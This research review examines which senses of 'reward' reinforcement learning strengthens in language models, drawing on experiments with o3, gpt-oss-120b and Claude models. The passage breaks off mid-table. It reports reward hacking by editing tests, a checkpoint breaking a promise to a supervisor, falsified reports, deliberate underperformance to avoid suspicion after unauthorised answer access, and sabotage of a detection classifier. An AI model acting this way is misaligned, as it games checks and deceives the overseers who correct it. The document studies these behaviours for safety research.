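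## Which meaning does reinforcement learning strengthen?

RL mainly strengthens the concepts of reward that a language model already has and uses during training. A model may have a concept of loyalty points but never use it while fixing a program, and the program's score will then do little to that concept. So the effect of RL on a concept of reward depends on when the model uses it and what the model does as a result.

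### From a score to a thought

In one attempt at the date function from the earlier example, the model writes "the tests probably cover leap years" in its reasoning and then handles 29 February correctly. Earlier training determined how likely that sentence was. The attempt scores above the group's average, so the update makes all of it more likely, including the sentence about tests, and strengthens the computations that produced that sentence. On similar tasks, the model will think about tests slightly more often.

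The algorithm does not record which sentence helped. If the attempt had opened with a remark about the weather, that remark would have become more likely too. But such remarks occur in good and bad attempts alike, so over many episodes the increases and decreases roughly cancel. A thought becomes steadily more likely only if the attempts that contain it score better than average.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised version of this process. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each a complete way of responding to prompts. Policy i controls a share w_i of the attempts and earns an average score r_i. The shares come from logits η_i, in the same way that a language model's token probabilities do. If training follows the gradient of the overall average score R̄, each logit changes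 at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

We can apply this to notions of reward by treating each notion as a policy. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the model thinks about | Share of attempts | Average score | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user would approve of | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.050 |
| What the grader will score highly | 0.03 | 0.80 | +0.006 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.056 |

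Thinking about the grader earns the highest average score, but thinking about the user grows almost eight times as fast at first because it occurs ten times as often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies with lower average scores eventually disappear, so only thinking about the grader would remain if training went on long enough and the average scores stayed the same.

The more often a meaning of "reward" comes to mind during training, the larger its share of the reinforcement. Its average score depends on how well it guides action and how often it disagrees with the grader. If the task is to write code that handles leap years, thinking of reward as dopamine doesn't help the model decide what to write. Thinking of it as the user's approval helps a lot, but lowers the score whenever the user would prefer an honest failure to code that passes the tests by special-casing them. This may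 be part of why OpenAI found that a model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during RL, while its tendency to favor one other party over another changed much less.

Reinforcement learning may never strengthen a notion of reward that the model too rarely acts on. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so reliably, after 40 steps with little progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. The models differed in size as well as starting probability, but raising or lowering the probability within a single model by further fine-tuning had the same effect. Clay and colleagues also found that rewarding partial progress can teach a model behaviour it almost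 never produced before. A model could therefore acquire a new notion of reward during RL if steps towards it also improved its score.

### When two notions recommend the same action

In ordinary training, a model would write the same code whether it aims for a high score from the grader or for the algorithm to receive a high number. The two notions have the same average score, so the reward favors neither. But the more common notion has a larger w_i, so it gets a larger push. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when several policies share the highest score, any initial lead one has over another keeps growing as long as some worse policy remains.

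Suppose the model thinks about the grader's verdict in 20 per cent of attempts and about the algorithm's number in 10 per cent, and does something less successful in the rest. Under the equation, by the time the less successful attempts have fallen to 5 per cent, the model thinks about the grader's verdict in 83 per cent of attempts and about the algorithm's number in 12 per cent. The ratio between the two has grown from two to one to about seven to one, although both always received the same score.

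Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, studied the same problem in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. One simulation has an aligned motive and a misaligned motive that succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere, along with a third motive that usually fails. The runs looked identical in training whatever the initial balance between the two successful motives. Outside training, only the run that began with more of the aligned motive turned out well. When two equally good options started out equally likely and each update used only a few samples, one option came to dominate by chance in some runs and the other in others. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition rather than evidence about language models. They include only one task, and the exact dynamics depend on how the equations represent the policy.

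Barzdukas and colleagues also tested a real language model, Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the prompt was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model chose each name about half the time. They then applied RL using only questions labelled A, and rewarded correct answers without mentioning the names. The model then almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B.

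This experiment shows that RL can select a whole pattern of behaviour that the model already has, including behaviour that training never scored. It does not test what happens when both characters earn equal reward, because Bob earned nothing on questions labelled A. The case is also artificial, since the researchers built both characters into the model themselves.

There is some evidence that earlier training has lasting effects in more realistic conditions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI systems in the pretraining corpus changes how aligned the resulting model is, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that a convention established by fine-tuning, such as answering in an Indian language's own script, can disappear quickly during RL if no reward depends on it. A notion of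 reward that makes no difference to the score might likewise disappear as a side effect of other changes to the parameters. When two notions score equally, the starting balance between them is probably the best guide to which one RL will strengthen, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome.

### When does reward-seeking overtake narrower habits?

A model doesn't need any notion of reward to score well. It can learn to check for leap years whenever it sees a date, and in the extreme it could memorise a good action for every training task. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, models the competition between such habits and reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*. Meinke sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. In a single environment, meaning a set of similar tasks with a grader, the average score is

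J = p · R_seek + (1 − p) · R_local

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, and R_seek and R_local are the average scores of reward-seeking attempts and of attempts that follow local habits. J is the average score over all attempts. Its slope with respect to p is R_seek − R_local, so training makes reward-seeking more common whenever it scores better. Its slope with respect to R_seek is p, so a rare kind of attempt improves slowly. Suppose R_seek is 0.6, R_local is 0.4 and p is 0.01. Attempts that follow local habits make up 99 per cent of the total, so their average score may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

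Reward-seeking can win out over local habits in one environment if it starts with a better score and spreads before they catch up. It can also win if both start with the same score but reward-seeking improves much faster.

Training in many environments can favour reward-seeking, because habits learned in one environment can transfer to others. A model that learns to think about the grader on maths problems may do the same on coding problems, whereas a trick for handling leap years is useful for few other problems. Meinke defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the required number by roughly the same factor. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity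 showed the same general pattern, provided that reward-seeking scored better on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Another assumption is that the two skills are completely separate, so getting better at dates by habit doesn't help an attempt that reasons about the grader. Meinke thinks this is unrealistic, and that dropping it would make reward-seeking win more easily. A commenter countered that reasoning about the grader takes extra effort, and that if it works only by drawing on local skill, training may improve the local skill instead. The link between diversity and reward-seeking is still a hypothesis. Meinke proposes testing the theory on models built to have known skill gaps, first in single environments and then in several at once.

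The theory also doesn't specify what a reward-seeker takes reward to be. Meinke told a commenter that such a model might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is stored at a particular place in memory. But the argument about transfer may apply to these notions too. Almost every training environment has something that scores the answer, but only some have a reader whose approval matters, and knowing where the number is stored helps in hardly any of them. If so, diverse training would favour a general notion, something like "whatever is scoring this", over more specific ones.

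### Whose reward counts as "my reward"?

Two models that both identify reward with the grader's score could still differ on whose scores matter. The 2026 post about on-episode and beyond-episode reward discusses whether a model will care only about its current episode or also about the rewards of other copies. According to the post, the habit of writing about an AI system as one individual may favour the broader notion, and training a model to have a consistent personality may reinforce it.

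RL works against the broader notion when episodes affect one another. Suppose several copies of a model work on the same codebase, and each gets a score for its own part. A copy that stops to help another loses points. A copy that tries to make the grader more lenient in later episodes wastes effort, and a monitor may catch it. Most current training with automatic checkers has few such interactions, so the two notions lead to the same actions there, and the initial balance between them matters most. A model with the broader notion might also hide it during training to keep training from removing it.

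The post's author tentatively gives 55 per cent to reward-seekers in the near future seeking reward only on the episode. The broader notion, seeking reward beyond the episode, gets the other 45 per cent: 25 per cent for models that protect that aim from training and 20 per cent for models that don't. The author also thinks a model could move from one notion to the other fairly easily, because only its idea of itself would have to change.

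A different argument for the narrow notion concerns whether the model's goal is indexical, meaning that what it refers to depends on who has it, as with the word "my". In reply, Meinke gives two reasons to expect the broader notion. First, Meinke argues that pretraining favours goals about things in the real world over goals tied to a single attempt, and cites as mild evidence a reward-hacking model that sabotaged safety research in a way that would help its later copies. Second, models increasingly hand work to copies of themselves, or continue a task after summarising their own notes, which gives them an incentive to identify with other instances. Meinke expects training on such tasks to be much more common at present than training in which copies compete.

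*General learned delegation by clones* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which a model learns to delegate parts of a task to clones that share its parameters. If the clones' work counts towards a single reward, it all belongs to one episode as this report defines the term. Such training would teach a model to optimize for more than its own stretch of text, but it would not reward the model for sacrificing one episode's score to raise another's. It therefore leaves the choice between on-episode and beyond-episode reward undecided, although it may lead the model to draw on the broader idea of self more often.

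Several years earlier, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo considered whether a model might learn to value reward in general, rather than reward in a particular episode. Ngo found this implausible and compared such a model to a person who cares about genetic fitness but doesn't distinguish their own from that of other species. Training never reinforces attempts to raise reward in other episodes, and Ngo expected "reward" to be a hard goal to learn anyway, because a model doesn't observe its reward while it acts. Christiano replied that models will understand the idea of reward during training, whereas humans knew nothing about genes while they were evolving. Pretraining strengthens this reply, because it exposes a language model to the general idea of reward long before the model receives any reward itself. The general idea could therefore be the one the model uses first, even though RL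 doesn't favour its wider scope.

### Why the context may matter

A notion's share of attempts can vary from one kind of prompt to another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for this. On its account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character.

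This helps explain the odd result that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can lead it to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly puts flaws in other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious.

Marks and colleagues also describe evidence that a conversation can change which character the model plays. Emotional exchanges, for instance, can move it away from its usual Assistant behaviour. Their account is about character, not word meanings, so applying it to reward is speculative. A chat with a grateful user most resembles writing about helpers, advisers and friends, who tend to care about approval. A coding task with a list of tests looks more like an exam or a programming contest, where people think about marks. A prompt that describes a simulated environment may resemble papers about RL agents, which bring reward functions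 to mind.

If so, RL on chats would mostly strengthen thoughts about approval, and RL on coding tasks would mostly strengthen thoughts about passing tests. A single model could finish training with a different notion of reward in each setting. How separate these notions stayed would depend on how much the model's representations of the different meanings of "reward" overlap.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. Owain Evans, who studies how narrow training affects models more broadly, guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour comes from personas. But according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview, Evans thinks reward hacking may reflect some motivation to maximise training reward that isn't fully part of the Assistant. If so, changing the context could change how the Assistant talks about reward without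 changing everything the model does to get it.

### Changing what a rewarded act means

In inoculation prompting, developers deliberately change the context of an unwanted behaviour, but not the behaviour itself, by adding an instruction to the training prompt that makes it acceptable. A model trained on insecure code no longer becomes broadly misaligned when the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

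A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the explanation works. Suppose that before training, the Assistant has a 90 per cent chance of being competent and honest, a 9 per cent chance of being careless and a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. Suppose also that the chance of inserting a security flaw without being asked is 1 per cent for the competent and honest character, 30 per cent for the careless one and 50 per cent for the malicious one. By Bayes' rule, one such flaw raises the probability of malice from 1 to about 12 per cent and lowers the probability of honest competence from 90 to about 22 per cent. If the user asks for the flaw and all three characters would comply equally often, the probabilities don't change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example illustrates why the same code can have different effects depending on whether the user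 asked for the flaw.

The same idea applies to notions of reward. When a model special-cases a test without permission, it may be thinking that the grader won't notice, and a high score strengthens that thought. If the prompt says that special-casing is fine, the model may think instead that the user wants it. The score is the same in both cases, but the update strengthens a different reason for the act. The wording of the instruction probably matters, because a prompt that tells the model to do whatever scores highest makes the act obedient but also makes the model practise thinking about the grader.

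Evans's experiments, as Qureshi reports them, show a limit to this method. Prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad training behaviour made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often came back when a prompt resembled the context in which the model had learned it. The innocent reason may have become common in most contexts while the other remained available in some.

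Edward James Young of Geodesic and colleagues tried to control where the bad behaviour would appear. Before the later stages of training, they gave the model Nemotron 120B invented documents saying that AI systems can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. They report that this confined misalignment to that mode. The model learned an explanation for the bad behaviour before training produced it, much as a model learns several ideas of reward from its pretraining corpus before it receives any reward.

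## What do models pursue when they act on beliefs about reward?

Invented documents can also help researchers find out what a model is aiming at. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that wants to satisfy the grader and a model that wants to satisfy users will write the same code. To tell them apart, researchers can change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of doing this, developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

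### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because capable models suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Someone who saw only the final answers would think both models put people first, although the one that sided with users was trying to please a grader.

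Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is further training on invented documents, written like pretraining text, to change what a model believes. For each belief they generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One was a script for an instructional video about list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. In this invented world, programs that used them passed the grader's quality checks 96 per cent of the time.

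Most of the beliefs concerned coding style. A programmer can build a list with a comprehension or a loop, put text in single or double quotes, and either catch errors or let the program stop. In each case, neither option is correct in general, so little besides the belief would lead a model to switch from one to the other. The researchers also excluded descriptions of how AI models behave from the documents, since a model could simply have imitated them.

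An early version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions. The model began writing list comprehensions because it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. In the same way, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it takes the grader's taste as evidence of what users like.

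The final design sets the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, such as double quotes, while the other party D prefers the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of answers that have the feature. Suppose the copy that associates double quotes with the grader uses them in 70 per cent of its answers, and the copy that associates them with users does so in 40 per cent. The gap is then 30 points in the grader's favour. If the model already liked double quotes, that would raise both rates, so most of the effect cancels out.

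The other party was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The law was a control because the researchers expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

Before averaging over several features, they converted each rate R to its log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)). A feature that already appears in 95 per cent of answers can rise by only 5 percentage points, however strongly the grader influences the model, but its log-odds can rise without limit. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and one from 90 to 99 per cent adds 2.4.

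### Can the method recover a known aim?

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues built three models with known aims. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to side with the chosen party in tasks where the parties disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing this party looked like the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the edited attempts.

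On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on list comprehensions. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, so a plausible explanation is that training moved the model towards users without fully reversing the preference. A small gap in the grader's favour is therefore weak evidence about a model's main aim. Differences between two versions of a model are more reliable, because the same documents and their accidental biases affect both.

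The researchers made such a comparison with two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on coding problems. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's separate impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

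The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to make tests pass would have little reason to write more list comprehensions just because a grader favored them. The training seems to have strengthened something broader than the goal of passing tests, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

The main experiment followed OpenAI's o3 model through RL. The researchers took four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe how the released o3 would behave. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a pair of the four parties, a style feature (of three) and a direction (of two). They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

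Averaged over these tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or the EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become more responsive to every party in the documents, those gaps should have grown too. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

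The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but uneven on some others. It comes from one training run, and each figure depends on a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a program, but to get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

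| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator.

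The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at nearly the same rate before it read the documents, so it did not learn this from them. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty led it to keep its promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that this is because both sets discuss promises and honesty at length.

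In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments and considered honestly reporting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, which would fail, and mark the attempt as a failure. So it promised not to use the tool, then used it. Here the model worked out a likely verdict instead of just repeating a preference from the documents. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

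### The grader's opinion, the score and the update

The experiments separate the grader from users, the leadership and the law, but they don't separate the grader's approval from the score it gives or the reinforcement that follows. In the documents, code that the grader likes also gets a higher score, which in RL would normally reinforce writing such code. A model could be pursuing the grader's approval, a high reward signal, or the survival of its present behaviour through the update. In all three cases, it would switch to double quotes once it believed that the grader preferred them.

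Any of the three fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes would produce the same gap, as would a model that pleases the grader only to avoid retraining.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly. A "grader" in their sense may be a reward model, a program that marks an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model after release. A monitor can pass an answer without any algorithm updating the model, so reward-seeking in their sense is closer to seeking a favourable verdict than to seeking the reward signal of RL textbooks.

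Meinke, who supervised the project, also leaves open how the model thinks of reward. In the reply mentioned earlier, he told a commenter that he was "not really saying anything about the ontology of how a model will think" about reward.

The same method could in principle separate more senses of "reward". Suppose the documents say that a grader prefers double quotes, but that a well-known fault reverses the sign of its style scores before the training update. A model that pursues the grader's approval should use double quotes, while one that pursues reinforcement of its behaviour should use single quotes. To separate a high score from its effects, researchers could invent a grader whose scores go into a public record but are never used in training.

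Such beliefs would be harder to implant. Even with simple beliefs, the o3 checkpoints and other models sometimes answered direct questions about the documents correctly but didn't use the information while coding. If a model ignored the reversed sign, it might be because it didn't care about the update or because it didn't think of the fault at the right moment.

The model's concept of a grader may also differ from the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect a good match, because any capable model has a reason to represent whatever assigns its reward. They also warn that heavy RL might give models concepts that ordinary text can't easily express. They regard their results as some evidence that the concepts match well enough. But even a loose match would be enough to produce a gap. If a model's concept were "whoever marks my work", documents about an OpenAI code grader would still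 affect it, whether or not it connected the grader with a training algorithm.

The experiments also leave out other possible aims. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models might influence them more than the grader does, but no pairing tested this.

### What models write about graders

Models sometimes write out their reasons before answering. In one evaluation, the user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

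In evaluations designed to bring out behaviour aimed at the grader, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. They therefore sometimes took such actions without explicitly reasoning about the grader. In some of the evaluations, they searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts.

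Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the story of the task. They found that metagaming increased over the same o3 run. But metagaming differs from reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model might notice that somebody is probably grading it and still decide to do what the user wants. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if the task itself describes the grader.

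Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model reasoning about a grader in training tasks whose prompts did not mention grading. In one, an early snapshot of the model had to add a post to a business's social media schedule. It listed what "the grader" might check, including a discount code, a web address and the absence of hashtags. In another, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed by the computer's clock. The model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

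Anthropic found these cases worrying because they suggest that the model put looking successful ahead of succeeding. It found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model. The system card also describes an evaluation transcript in which a version without the usual safeguards had to balance two requirements. The model favoured the one that a grader could easily check, because it thought the grader probably couldn't verify the other. It seems to have had in mind what a grader can detect, which may be narrower than what a fully informed grader would approve of.

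Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. According to Højmark and colleagues, it then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious if anyone checked. This is harder to explain as a simple pursuit of high scores, since a model that wanted only the highest score would have submitted the perfect answers, unless it expected someone to cancel the score. Its reasoning fits a concern with how the result would look to an inspector.

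### What might "to get higher reward" mean?

When a model writes "To get higher reward, I should do X", its meaning can be unclear. Turner has listed four possible readings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, as a person might say that an essay deserves a good mark. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining, where AI systems often reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal. Or it may value reward for its own sake, a possibility his 2022 essay argued against.

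The SDF experiments help somewhat in choosing between these readings, though they test behaviour and not the word "reward" itself. A loose notion of doing well doesn't explain why a model would choose the quotation marks its grader prefers over the ones its users prefer. The behaviour of the late o3 checkpoint therefore suggests that beliefs about graders have some influence on what the model does.

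The model may instead be playing the part of a reward-chasing AI, a pattern it learned in pretraining. A model that plays this part consistently will change its quotation marks when it learns what the grader likes, so it may be hard to distinguish from a model that actually pursues reward. However, how it plays the part should depend on its idea of what such an AI is like. A model that was only playing the part should become less sensitive to grader preferences if documents convinced it that advanced AI systems usually ignore their graders.

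Researchers would have to change what a model believes about the consequences of pleasing a grader to tell whether it pursues reward as a means or as an end. Members of the Apollo team have proposed measuring whether a model responds to beliefs about the grader's power over its long-term goals. A model that seeks approval only to avoid retraining should stop trying to please a grader once it believes the verdict cannot lead to retraining, while a model that values the verdict itself should keep trying.

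### Thoughts about graders that models don't write down

A model's written reasoning may not mention graders at all. Højmark and colleagues note that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5 per cent of the RL episodes it sampled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, studies such awareness in more detail, using a different version of the model from the one released.

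The researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short descriptions, to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The researchers called most cases nominal, meaning the model seemed only to register that a grader existed. In exploitative cases, the model seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions. These cases occurred almost entirely in environments that Anthropic had already identified as vulnerable to cheating.

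In one transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history, where the task did not forbid it from looking. It copied a name from the solution and defended the choice as concise. A tool that describes the model's computations in words described it as reasoning that its choice had to look like good engineering practice. The tool can produce descriptions that do not match those computations, so the example is only suggestive.

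Anthropic therefore checked the tool's results against an independent measure. The researchers compared activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations for longer versions, which added, for example, that a language model would judge the code. Transcripts that the tool had marked as grader-aware tended to score higher on the resulting directions. In the vulnerable environments, both kinds of awareness increased over training.

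When steered away from these directions, the model less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that it also received lower rewards in training. The grader representations were less active in ordinary use, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed them.

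These results suggest that the model was trying to impress a judge, at least partly through presentation. A model concerned only with whether its code passed the tests would gain nothing from a sentence about following instructions. But all the phrases Anthropic used for steering mentioned training as well as a grader or judge. The directions may therefore represent being in training, having a judge, or a mixture of the two. None of the phrases mentioned the size of a reward or a change to the parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the model was thinking about those.

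Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks discussed earlier, but did not find it. Anthropic suggests that the model may build the concept from simpler parts. If so, the model might combine its general ideas of a test, a judge and training, without a separate feature for "the grader". Anthropic also says that the feature may exist and that its search may have missed it.

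### Imitation, tampering and sabotage

Text can change how a model behaves without making reward its goal. In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. The models became more flattering and more deceptive in their reasoning, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Documents that said Claude never reward hacks did not have this effect. Further training similar to Anthropic's usual post-training removed the most serious behaviour.

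The documents were about Claude's character, so the models may just have been imitating Claude as the documents described it. Højmark and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of imitation by describing only what graders liked. Hu's result supports the idea that what people write about AI and reward can affect how a model behaves, but it doesn't favour any particular sense of "reward".

The clearest test of whether a model pursues a high reward signal is to let it change the signal directly. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, beginning with flattery. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that calculated their reward. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

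Turner cites this as support for his prediction, and the rate is far below the 70 per cent that his test requires. It is evidence against those models strongly pursuing the output of the reward function. But the models are old, and later ones have gone through much more RL. A model might also pursue a high reward and still leave the code alone because it recognises that tampering is forbidden. The few cases in which the models did edit the code are hard to interpret, because earlier training had rewarded other kinds of cheating, and editing the reward code may have been another instance of the same behaviour.

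The opposite problem arises when a model misbehaves without gaining anything in the present episode. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2025, trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and it went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Asked to help build a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time, even though a worse classifier could not raise its score on that task.

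A model that wanted only a high score for the current episode would have had no reason to commit this sabotage. Meinke cites the result as mild evidence for the broader notion of "my reward". That reading is possible, but the model also misbehaved where no reward was at stake. On the persona account, training a model to cheat makes it more like a character who cheats, and such a character may dislike anything that detects cheating. The sabotage would then come from hostility to oversight and involve no concept of reward.

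### Which senses fit the results?

The table lists the senses of reward, and in some cases other explanations, that fit each result.

| Result | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint sides with the grader over users and leadership | The grader's verdict, the reward signal or the effect of the update | Approval of users or developers as the strongest aim |
| Reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b responds more to the grader's taste in code | The grader's verdict, the reward signal or the effect of the update | Passing tests as the only aim |
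| Early Opus 4.8 snapshot works from an imagined checklist | A checker's result or the grader's verdict | The user's satisfaction as the only aim |
| Mythos Preview submits a worse answer than it could | The opinion of anyone who inspects the work | The highest possible score as the only aim |
| Steering against grader awareness changes how Claude presents its code | A judge's opinion, or a general idea of being in training | Correct code as the only aim |
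| Models trained on documents about Claude's reward hacking start to cheat | Imitation of a character | No particular sense |
| Models rarely edit the code for their reward | Any aim other than raising the reward signal directly | The reward function's output as a strong aim in those models |
| Model sabotages a classifier for reward hacking | Reward in other episodes, or hostility to oversight | The current episode's score as the only aim |

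A favourable verdict from whatever is checking the work would explain more of these results than any other single sense of "reward". The checker could be a test program, a language model that judges style, or an inspector who might be suspicious of a perfect score. This sense is also close to the general notion of reward that, as suggested earlier, diverse training might favour. The published reasoning is mostly about what a grader will check, accept or mark as a failure, so the number that the algorithm uses is a less natural explanation for it.

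However, these results come from different models, and even a single model may use different notions of reward in different settings. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can vary with the kind of task, and nearly all their measurements concern code. Repeating their experiment with letters or advice, where a model has more reason to think about the reader, could show whether it still prioritizes the grader.

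## What is an ontological crisis, and why was reward thought to escape it?

A model that wants a good verdict from a grader may know little about how grading works, and what it learns later could leave it unsure what it wanted. De Blanc (2011) studied this problem for agents in general in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including what exists and what states the environment can be in. If an agent's goal refers to one ontology and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent then has to work out what the goal means before it can plan.

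De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can score any arrangement of atoms. If it then switches to quantum physics, its new model may have no atoms for the old scoring rule to apply to.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc represents the goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to each state of the old model, O₀. When the agent comes to believe a new model, O₁, it needs a translation φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀. It can then score a new state s by translating it and applying the old function:

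U_new(s) = U(φ(s)), or U∘φ for short

A new state may not match any single old state, so φ gives probabilities over old states. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1, and with probability 0.3 to one worth 0, its utility is 0.7.

The choice of φ depends only on how well each model can predict what the other predicts, not on what the states are called. Suppose the agent wants to know what will happen if it moves left. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its present state into the old model, predict the effect of the move there, and translate the result back using a second map. With good maps, the two answers agree for every action, and they also agree when the agent starts from the old model. After translation, the models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the KL divergence, and a program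 adjusts both maps step by step to reduce the sum.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five places. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which de Blanc did not consider.

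| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
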